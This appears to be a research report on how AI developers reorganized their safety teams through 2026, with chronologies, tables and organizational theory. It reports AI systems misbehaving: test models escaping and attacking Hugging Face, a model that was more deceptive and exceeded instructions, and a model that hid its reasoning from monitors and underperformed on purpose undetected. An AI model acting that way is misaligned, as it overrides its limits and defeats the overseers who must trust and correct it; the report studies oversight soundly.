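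But this is a very unusual line organization. It controls reactor design, crew training and operating rules. Its director traditionally serves for eight years, much longer than most senior officers stay in a post, and is responsible to the Department of Energy as well as the Navy. The program can leave safety to its engineers partly because the commanders who want ships at sea do not decide the engineers' budget or promotions.

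## The public record of reorganized safety teams at AI developers

Researchers studying safety teams at AI developers have to rely mostly on leaked memos, short company statements and the accounts of people who have left, whereas those who investigated Wells Fargo could search 35 million documents. These sources are good enough for a chronology, because journalists follow the big developers closely and the companies seldom deny that a change took place.

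The table lists 20 changes at five companies. Five of the changes created a unit, and the other 15 moved, split, cut or closed one. A change counts as a regrouping, not absorption, if the team only got a new manager or was grouped with different teams, without moving into a line unit or a department with different aims. In the last column, "announced" means that the company or the unit's own head made the change public, and "leak" means that journalists reported it first.

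| Date | Unit | Move | Where people and tasks went | What came before | Firm's stated reason | Sourcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feb 2021 | Google: Ethical AI | Regrouping | A larger responsible AI group, still in Google Research | Timnit Gebru's exit | A single center of expertise | Leak, confirmed |
| Sep 2022 | Meta: Responsible Innovation (about 24 people) | Dissolution | Most to similar work elsewhere, with no guarantee of a job | Meta's first fall in quarterly revenue | A shift to teams for specific issues | Leak, confirmed |
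| Mar 2023 | Microsoft: ethics and society (last 7 of about 30) | Dissolution | Earlier transfers to other teams; the last seven lost their jobs | 10,000 layoffs; launch of Bing's chatbot | Growth of responsible AI staff elsewhere | Leak, confirmed |
| Jul 2023 | OpenAI: Superalignment | Creation | Research division | ChatGPT's success | Need for ways to control superhuman AI | Announced |
| Oct 2023 | OpenAI: Preparedness | Creation | A new team under Aleksander Mądry | Safety pledges to the White House | Need to assess catastrophic risks | Announced |
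| Nov 2023 | Meta: Responsible AI | Merger into the line | Most to generative AI products, the rest to AI infrastructure | Meta's push into generative AI | Staff would go on supporting responsible AI | Leak, confirmed |
| Jan 2024 | Google: Responsible Innovation | Transfer, at least in part | Probably Trust and Safety | Its leader's exit | Work would continue in a stronger form | Leak, confirmed |
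| Feb 2024 | Google DeepMind: AI Safety and Alignment | Creation | Existing safety teams plus new ones | Launch of Gemini | Safety of present and future models | Announced |
| Apr 2024 | Google: Responsible AI teams | Merger into the line | From Google Research to DeepMind | Scandal over Gemini's images of people | Closeness to model building | Announced |
| May 2024 | OpenAI: Superalignment | Dissolution | Other research projects | Exits of both leaders | Closer integration with research | Leak, confirmed |
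| May 2024 | Anthropic: Jan Leike's alignment team | Creation | Research division | Leike's exit from OpenAI | Continuation of his earlier work | Announced |
| Sep 2024 | OpenAI: Mission Alignment | Creation | A new team under Joshua Achiam | Exit of the chief technology officer | Promotion of the company's mission | Announced |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI: AGI Readiness | Dissolution | Several other teams | Its head's exit | None reported | Announced |
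| Apr 2025 | OpenAI: Preparedness | Partial dissolution | Work to several teams, governance to an internal committee | Its head's move to another job | A single body to govern the work | Announced |
| Oct 2025 | Meta: risk review | Job cuts | Software took over more of the reviews | 600 job cuts in Meta's AI division | More consistent reviews | Leak, confirmed |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI: Mission Alignment (7 people) | Dissolution | Other teams | None reported | Routine reorganization | Leak, confirmed |
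| Mar 2026 | Anthropic: three research teams | Regrouping | The new Anthropic Institute | Dispute with the Pentagon | Study of AI's effects on society | Announced |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI: safety teams | Merger into the line | Under Mia Glaese, head of research and safety | Faster training and releases | An earlier role in decisions | Leak, confirmed |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI: Preparedness | Dissolution or change of head | Separate leaders for each kind of risk | Attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face | "Streamlining"; OpenAI denies a closure | Leak, disputed |
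| Sep 2026 (planned) | Google: responsibility team (about 90 people) | Transfer | From DeepMind to global affairs | Change of leadership at DeepMind | Part of a wider reorganization | Leak |

### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that Microsoft moved most of the team's roughly 30 members to other teams in October 2022 and dismissed the last seven in March 2023. They had obtained a recording of a meeting that October, in which a vice president explained that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence of a commercial motive.

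Microsoft said publicly that it had been adding people who work on responsible AI, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI. By its own count, nearly 350 people did such work in May 2023, about a third of them full-time, and more than 400 did by the end of the year. Microsoft thus closed a team while the number of people doing related work was rising. But the surviving office had a different job from the closed team, which had helped designers follow the company-wide rules that the office wrote.

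Meta has closed two teams of this kind. In September 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal, members of the Responsible Innovation team, who advised on the possible harms of new products, had to find other jobs in the company. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the division that builds generative AI products. The second change is absorption in the strict sense, because people who had checked Meta's models for problems such as unfairness now worked for the people who made them.

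In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the department that reviews new products for privacy and other risks. The executive in charge told staff that automated reviews had made the results more accurate and reliable. Some of the work therefore went to software instead of another department, and none of the four moves describes that well. Meta's reason is plausible for routine checks with clear rules but less convincing for a product unlike any the software has handled.

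### Google's teams between research and public policy

Google's ethics and safety staff have worked at various times in its research division, DeepMind, a trust and safety department, and global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy.

The first of these moves followed a dispute over a research paper critical of Google's technology. Gebru, who led the Ethical AI group with Margaret Mitchell, said that Google fired her by email in December 2020. Google said that it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021, according to Fortune (2021), Google took the group away from Megan Kacholia, an executive whom employees had criticized for dismissing Gebru. It put the group under Marian Croak, an engineering vice president who took charge of responsible AI across Google Research. Replacing Kacholia partly met the staff's wishes, but the conflict continued, and Google dismissed Mitchell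 the next day.

When Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in April 2023, it left responsible AI work in Google Research, under James Manyika (Fortune, 2023). In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving the Responsible AI teams to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It said it had also recently moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing.

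One of those other teams was probably Responsible Innovation, a small group that reviewed projects against Google's AI principles. WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that the group had lost its leader that January. The group had been part of Google's global affairs division. In August 2026, Google decided to send DeepMind's responsibility team to the same division, which had kept Responsible Innovation for only a few years.

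The responsibility team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal saw the internal email announcing the transfer, and some members of the team asked to join research groups instead. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the change to early September.

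This is hard to reconcile with what Google said in 2024. If responsibility staff work better near the people who build the models, the company needs a separate reason for moving them away again, and saying that the move is part of a wider reorganization does not explain it.

The wider reorganization was real, though. On August 5, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to start a company (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the rest of Google was gradually absorbing the laboratory. A company that is winding down a laboratory's separate administration will tend to move the laboratory's policy and responsibility staff into the matching corporate departments, whatever it thinks of their work.

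The move may also be a smaller change for the staff than it seems. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, has overseen legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams together, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*. Some of DeepMind's safety staff therefore already shared an executive with its policy staff.

### OpenAI from Superalignment to the July 2026 merger

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It lasted ten months, until May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over Leike's duties, then moved to Anthropic that August.

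In most timelines, such as Gizmodo's, the team dissolved because Leike left. But Trends MENA's *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks* reported that OpenAI had begun to dissolve it weeks earlier and was moving its members to other projects. The order matters because losing both leaders would be an ordinary reason to close a team, but if the dissolution was already under way, it could have prompted them to leave.

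AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on how well the company and the world were preparing for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI able to do most economically valuable work. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 after more than six years because he wanted to work with fewer constraints, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI distributed his team among other groups. Brundage wrote in his farewell post that the team's economists would join the company's chief economist and that he was handing some projects to a new team, Mission Alignment. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment in early 2026, so anyone following one of those projects would have had to look for it in three places within a year and a half.

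Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the Mission Alignment team on September 25, 2024, the same day the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported the team's closure. Its seven members moved to other teams, and its leader, Achiam, became "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed this to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, and called it the kind of routine reorganization that fast-moving companies go through.

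It isn't clear how much oversight the team did. Platformer describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission, Ropek describes it as making AI systems safe and trustworthy, and Gizmodo took it for a successor to Superalignment. If Platformer's description is accurate, OpenAI lost some internal advocates for its mission when it closed the team, but it didn't lose a check on its models.

The July 2026 merger affected many more people. Maxwell Zeff of WIRED saw a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became his interim replacement and reported to Glaese.

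Chen gave somewhat different reasons inside and outside the company. In the memo, he said that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. In a statement to WIRED, he emphasized that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The two reasons are compatible, and the second is the standard case for involving safety teams early. Glaese's background in alignment research rather than product counts in OpenAI's favor. However, some of these teams also evaluate finished models, and the case for early involvement is weaker for them.

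Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI has folded its safety organization into a structure under a research leader. If the first merger had been complete and lasted, OpenAI would have had little left to merge. Either safety had separated from research again after the first merger, as the swing theory would predict, or that merger mostly changed the organization chart.

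The merger was also one of many changes. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists seven senior people who left or said they would leave between July and mid-August. Four worked on safety or ethics: Heidecke, Achiam, the ethics head Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The other three ran applications, operations and sales. One person told Axios that the company was finally clearing out underperforming leaders as it prepared to go public. OpenAI has also used the argument about closeness for staff outside safety. In September 2025, it gave a very similar reason for moving the 14 or so people who shape its models' personality into the larger group that prepares models for release.

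Some staff had lost a manager before the merger. The model policy team works out how ChatGPT should respond to users in a crisis. Its head, Andrea Vallone, was due to leave at the end of 2025, and OpenAI planned to have the team report directly to Heidecke until it replaced her, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. Heidecke announced his own departure in July 2026.

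### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

Preparedness, the OpenAI team that assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, has had three heads. Mądry, a professor at MIT, set up the team in 2023. OpenAI moved him to another research job in July 2024, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and held the post for less than a year. In April 2025 he announced that he had become an intern at the company to write code again. By then, according to a freelance journalist's newsletter, Obsolete, OpenAI had spread the team's work across several teams and put its governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. In February 2026 the company hired a third head, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic. He still held the post at the time of the July merger, according to Engadget's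 *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in other teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The company described the change as streamlining before its share sale. Altman had been asking employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

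OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain, "our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that Scandinaro no longer leads Preparedness but that nothing else about the team had changed. He now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

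Journalists handled the denial differently. Engadget apologized for publishing inaccurate information. Constantin added OpenAI's response, left the original article unchanged and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Engadget also wrote of staff cuts, while Constantin found no sign of any.

The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that a separate leader handles each type of risk and that the post of head of Preparedness is vacant or gone. They disagree about whether those leaders and their staff still make up a team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI dissolved the unit, while OpenAI says it only removed a layer of management, which would not count as absorption.

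The new arrangement may have an innocent explanation, which is that OpenAI matched its managers to its published policy on catastrophic risks. Since April 2025, that policy has tracked the same three areas that OpenAI named. The arrangement also closely resembles the one OpenAI had between Candela's departure and Scandinaro's arrival, so what the Financial Times described as a closure may have been a return to how the company had worked for most of the previous year.

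An outsider would still want to know who combines the three leaders' findings, because a model might be only moderately dangerous in each area but much more dangerous when someone uses its hacking and biology capabilities together. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group may combine the findings, and OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by briefly describing the procedure.

Critics objected to the timing as much as to the change. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that OpenAI made the decision days after disclosing that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cyert and March's theory predicts that an accident will push a firm towards separate oversight, but OpenAI either reduced that separation or left it unchanged. However, Chen's memo shows that a reorganization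 of safety work was already under way in early July, so OpenAI may have planned the change to Preparedness before it disclosed the incident.

### Units that developers created, enlarged or left alone

Google DeepMind formed its AI Safety and Alignment organization in February 2024 from existing and new teams. Its group for the safety of artificial general intelligence grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first eight months of 2024, its leaders wrote that August. Google was rearranging its responsible AI staff in the same months, so an account of only those rearrangements would leave out this growth.

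Some people who left OpenAI continued their work elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to lead a new team working on much the same problems as Superalignment had, and Vallone later joined him there. The industry as a whole may therefore have lost less safety research than OpenAI did, although a team at Anthropic can't check OpenAI's models before launch.

In March 2026 Anthropic combined three research teams in the Anthropic Institute, under its co-founder Jack Clark. One was the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and had previously belonged to the company's policy division. Like Google, Anthropic has therefore put people who test for catastrophic risks close to its policy staff. Anthropic also gives line managers formal safety duties. In October 2024 it made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, the "responsible scaling officer" who sees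 that it follows its own safety policy. A bank supervisor would probably object, since Kaplan also helps run the research that the policy restricts.

Two bodies above or outside the product teams have lasted longer than most units in the table. Microsoft has kept its Office of Responsible AI since 2019. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a launch. The company separated the committee from its management in September 2024.

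xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no row in the table. CNN reported in January 2026 that several members of its small safety team had recently left. The next month, Musk answered critics by arguing that safety was everyone's job and that separate safety departments were powerless bodies for calming outsiders. This is close to Meyer and Rowan's view of such departments, but it doesn't follow that a company is safer without one. The results of Kalev and her colleagues count against leaving the work to everyone.

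### Patterns in the table

Of the 15 changes to existing units, five were clear dissolutions, three were mergers into line departments, two were transfers to another staff department, two were regroupings and one was a round of job cuts. The other two were the changes to Preparedness. None was only a renaming, probably because journalists would not bother to report one.

OpenAI accounts for six of the 15, all between May 2024 and July 2026, or about one every five months. The phone makers in Raveendran's study changed their top-level units far less often, about once every four years. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI, because small teams inside any large company move more often than whole divisions.

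In at least eight of the 15 cases, the unit lost or replaced a leader at about the time of the reorganization. Small teams often form around one person's interests, and managers may see little point in keeping such a team after that person leaves. But the leader doesn't always leave first. Brundage's departure seems to have led OpenAI to close AGI Readiness, whereas Heidecke left after his teams were merged. The loss of a leader is therefore a good indicator that a safety team is about to change or has just changed, but it doesn't show which caused the other.

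Companies also announce new teams more readily than changes to existing ones. The company or the new team's head announced all five creations. Of the other 15 changes, journalists were the first to report 11, and two became public because the unit's head posted about leaving the job. Companies announced only the remaining two, when Google in April 2024 and Anthropic in March 2026 moved existing teams. Most companies would rather announce a new team than a closed one, so this pattern is weak evidence of bad faith. But anyone who relies on company announcements will overestimate how many safety teams there are and how stable they are.

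Google in 2024 and OpenAI twice justified reorganizations by saying they would bring safety work closer to research or model building. OpenAI called the end of Mission Alignment routine and reportedly described the change to Preparedness as streamlining. Microsoft, Meta and Google also said that similar work would continue, but this does not explain why they made the changes. Outsiders can almost never check whether a reorganization was routine. The claim about closeness is the easiest to check, because a company could publish how many days before launch its safety staff first saw each model.

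The swing theory fits the two longest histories fairly well. OpenAI's Preparedness began as a separate team, lost its leader and was dispersed in 2025, then got a new leader in February 2026 and lost him that summer. Google moved responsible AI staff towards the model builders and later moved a responsibility team away from them. But the theory requires managers to be responding to the drawbacks of the current structure, and neither company has said it was doing so. Brunsson and Olsen's theory, in which new managers keep repeating old reforms, fits the same events equally well.

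The timing of new units gives decoupling theory some support. OpenAI announced Preparedness in October 2023, days before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. It announced Mission Alignment on the day it lost its chief technology officer. The timing of both fits a company seeking to reassure outsiders, although Altman also had vacancies to fill when he announced Mission Alignment, and he announced several other appointments along with Achiam's.

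Gizmodo, which is otherwise sarcastic about OpenAI, offers a generous reading of the whole sequence. It says that the industry is young and that the points at which a product needs a safety check may keep shifting as companies learn how to build it. The article adds that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI moved Heidecke's teams in order to release products faster. That was a fair judgement in July 2026, but the recording from Microsoft suggests that companies sometimes reorganize ethics staff under commercial pressure and give the public another reason.

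### How far to trust the chronology

The many articles about a reorganization often rely on one document. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, Engadget, Gizmodo and Stan all rely on Zeff's report of Chen's memo. Almost everything published about the end of Preparedness comes from the Financial Times, and almost everything about Google's transfer comes from The Wall Street Journal. If the original reporter misread a document, a dozen other articles will have repeated the mistake. Engadget believes it repeated one.

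Employees who leak are likely to be the ones who dislike a change, because staff who were glad to move closer to the model builders have no reason to call a journalist. Company statements tend to present the change favorably, and they are usually too short to give more than confirmation of a transfer, leaving out how many people moved and what they now do.

The number of team closures in the table is a poor way to rank companies. OpenAI's large share may partly reflect close press coverage. OpenAI also created more separate, named teams than its rivals did, and closing a named team leaves a public record. xAI looks stable in the table because it never had a safety department to close.

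The table also omits changes that did not involve a reorganization. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Most had left one at a time. These are one person's estimates, but if they are roughly right, OpenAI lost more safety researchers through resignations than the whole Mission Alignment team had members.

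## Whether safety work kept its independence and visibility after reorganization

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI merged its safety teams into research, while Google planned to move its responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs. Both reorganizations included the people who test the companies' models for catastrophic risks. If safety staff get their influence from working close to the model builders, OpenAI's change should increase that influence and Google's should reduce it.

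### Two moves in opposite directions

The table applies the eight signs of independence and visibility to both companies in June and autumn 2026. "Unknown" means that outsiders cannot tell.

| | OpenAI before | OpenAI after | Google before | Google after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Independence** | | | | |
| Pay and budget | Unknown | Weak: safety reports to an executive with research duties | Weak: the team belongs to the laboratory it checks | Mixed: free of the laboratory, but in a department that lobbies |
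| Power to delay a launch | Mixed: staff advise and the chief executive decides | Mixed: same rule, but OpenAI cancelled a release over test results | Unknown | Unknown |
| Access to the board | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Protection from removal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Visibility** | | | | |
| Named unit and head | Strong: safety systems and Preparedness each had a known head | Mixed: safety has a known head, but the status of Preparedness is in dispute | Mixed: known mainly from the press | Mixed: known mainly from the press |
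| Identifiable staff | Unknown | Unknown | Mixed: about 90 people, according to a leak | Mixed: about 90 people, according to a leak |
| Published findings | Mixed: detailed reports under the company's name | Mixed: detailed reports under the company's name | Mixed: reports under the company's name | Unknown |
| Contact with outsiders | Strong: outside groups tested models | Mixed: outside tests continued, but OpenAI dismissed a researcher who dealt with one group | Unknown | Unknown |

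Half of the 32 entries are unknown, and 11 of those 16 concern independence. In reorganization memos, firms name a team's new executive but seldom mention who sets the team's bonuses or whether its head ever meets the directors alone.

OpenAI's reorganization seems to have made its safety staff less independent. Critics argue that safety staff inside research have less leverage to block a product than staff who report separately, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Saachi Jain is only the interim head of safety systems, so she also has more reason than most to please the executive she reports to if she wants to keep the job.

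Google's change is harder to score because testers who leave one department can become dependent on another. Once they leave DeepMind, its executives no longer control their careers. But their new department has to present Google well to governments, so a finding that Gemini could help someone make a biological weapon would be unwelcome there too. DIGITIMES reported that some people inside Google feared the team would find it harder to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. That concern is about access, which the table doesn't cover. Testers need early versions of a model and help from the engineers who built it, and they now have to ask another department for both.

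That department was also under strain. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that DeepMind's restructuring followed delays to its models and the loss of several well-known people. Engineers who are already behind schedule have less time for outside testers. Without dated records of access or a known dispute over a launch, nobody outside Google can say whether the team lost influence. OpenAI has left a much fuller record, but the evidence in it is mixed.

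### A resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic in early October. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He was therefore well placed to judge how much attention the company paid to those reports.

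Robinson objects to OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. One of his examples was the attack that OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face during testing. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning prevent a single mistake from causing a disaster.

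OpenAI replied through a spokesperson in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). The company said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of these measures are particular safeguards, but Robinson's main objection was that the company sprints from one launch to the next, and better monitoring would not slow it down.

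The essay is good evidence that an experienced insider thought safety work had too little influence, but weak evidence that the July merger was to blame, because OpenAI was releasing products by trial and error long before then. Robinson described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, which resembles Vaughan's account of NASA more than a story about executives suppressing a safety team. Some readers online objected that people who resign on principle should disclose how much stock they hold. His holdings might be relevant to his motives, but not to whether the safety reports got enough time.

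His resignation matters for visibility whatever its cause, because outsiders learn what OpenAI's tests found mainly through the reports he oversaw. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes him as having "previously led" the transparency work, so he may have handed it over before he left.

The dismissals bear more directly on independence. OpenAI confirmed on October 1 that it had parted ways with three researchers. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The information allegedly went to an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company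 information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and took care to remove sensitive details before he shared anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

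Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was justified in punishing the researchers without knowing what they shared. OpenAI had good reason to guard details of its security after its models broke into another firm's servers, and employees can break rules while doing approved work. But if the messages contained only what METR needed for its investigation, OpenAI punished the kind of outside contact that makes oversight visible. 爱范儿 reported that Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but said the kind of information shared was crucial to whether such a drastic step was justified.

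The dismissals could weaken oversight even if all three were justified. The researchers fear that how the company communicated about their case has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. An evaluator who is unsure what they are allowed to share will probably tell METR less. Unlike a bank's risk officer, the researchers had no outside supervisor to examine the reasons for their dismissal and could appeal only to OpenAI's own oversight groups and the public.

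### A paused training run and a cancelled release

In the same months OpenAI repeatedly slowed its own work for safety reasons. The main dates come from its own documents:

- **July.** After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some training of its next model, Astra.
- **August 7.** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements.
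- **August 28.** OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It had held the run back until new safety requirements were in place.
- **September 1.** OpenAI rated Astra Critical and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over the previous several weeks.
- **September 3.** OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. It had never given a model this rating before. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its first conclusion about Astra the previous night, which suggests that test results were reaching decision-makers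 quickly.

The training pause is the best documented of these facts, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives its length. The model went on sale 27 days after the first warning, but OpenAI did not publish the original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the release was delayed.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a handful of partners, even though it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A safety organization with no influence after the merger would have struggled to obtain that limit. But the rating also had some commercial value, because a company that wants to sell cybersecurity benefits when people hear that its model can find flaws nobody else has found.

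The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain explained that it had scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. So less than three months after the merger, the interim head of safety systems publicly cited her team's results as the reason for abandoning a product.

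Both faults would also have annoyed customers, so OpenAI could justify the decision on commercial grounds, as firms could for much of the work that Ahlawat and colleagues studied. A harder test of Jain's influence would be a model that served customers perfectly but had become better at helping people make a biological weapon.

The finding and the outcome are public, but OpenAI's documents don't mention anyone who wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. The case is therefore weaker evidence of independence than a recorded dispute with line managers would be. Executives who favor merging safety into research could reply, perhaps rightly, that good integration prevents such disputes because researchers share the evaluators' standards. But a company will announce a launch it has stopped and keep quiet about one that went ahead over its evaluators' objections, so the public record overstates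 how often safety staff win.

### What OpenAI's safety reports disclosed

OpenAI kept publishing detailed results after the merger, including unflattering ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which it released with Astra, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. Together with the announcement two days earlier, it allows a rough comparison:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
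| Refused attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems in tests based on the Hugging Face incident | 56% of tests | None |
| Serious warning flags in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
| Ease of monitoring its reasoning | Baseline | Lower |

OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working on a task. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

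This weakness also makes the favorable results harder to interpret. The monitoring system OpenAI describes checks a model's reasoning as well as its actions. If a similar system produced the flags in the coding simulation, a model that reveals less in its reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving any better. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, such as the tests based on the Hugging Face attack. But means-ends decoupling could start this way, with a carefully run procedure that measures its target less well each year.

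The disclosure of the problem is some evidence that the team was visible, but it did not prevent the launch. OpenAI argued that the weakness appeared mostly when researchers instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. Launching on that basis was a reasonable judgement, but an outsider can't tell whether the people who study monitoring agreed with it.

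The figures compare two models, so they are weak evidence about the people who tested them. A new training method could improve every score in the table even if the safety staff lost half their budget. To compare the reports themselves fairly, a researcher would count the findings that weighed against release, the outside groups that tested the model, and the days between the final test and the launch, for several models from before and after July 2026. Knowing how much each report changed afterwards would also help. OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card, the full safety report, that it had revised some of the alignment tests by September 22.

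Readers also can't easily tell which team produced a finding. The August 7 announcement lists only OpenAI as its author, so if the staff who measured Astra's hacking ability moved to another department next year, the next report could look the same. Google's reports have the same problem, and no one has published a count of the responsibility team's work before and after its transfer.

### How the predictions fared

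The theories led to different predictions about independence and visibility after a reorganization. Some predictions have been more accurate than others, though the longest follow-up here is only a few months.

| Theory | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Decoupling** | Poor fit: test results changed a launch, though under intense scrutiny | Good fit only if the team keeps its name and loses access |
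| **Separation and integration** | Partial fit: closer links, but evaluators may lose their distinct view | Poor fit: more separation, with no known new links |
| **Case for early involvement** | Good fit: evaluators can now block a model before staff use it | Poor fit: the team moved away from development |
| **Swing theory** | Good fit: influence should outlast a merger for a while | Unclear: Google has not said that closeness caused problems |
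| **Reform as routine** | Partial fit: explains frequent changes, not a cancelled release | Good fit: the move was part of a wider reorganization |
| **One goal at a time** | Partial fit: an accident brought caution, but not a separate team | Poor fit: delays to models should push safety towards the line |
| **Resource dependence** | Good fit if outside pressure gave the safety staff their influence | Good fit if Google needs the team mainly to deal with governments |

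The simple version of decoupling theory fits OpenAI worst, because a purely symbolic safety team would not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. A more careful version would attribute this to outside scrutiny. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, 42 state attorneys general were investigating it, and its models had just attacked another company, Hugging Face. Meyer and Rowan expect closer control when outsiders can judge the results, as they can with an attack like this.

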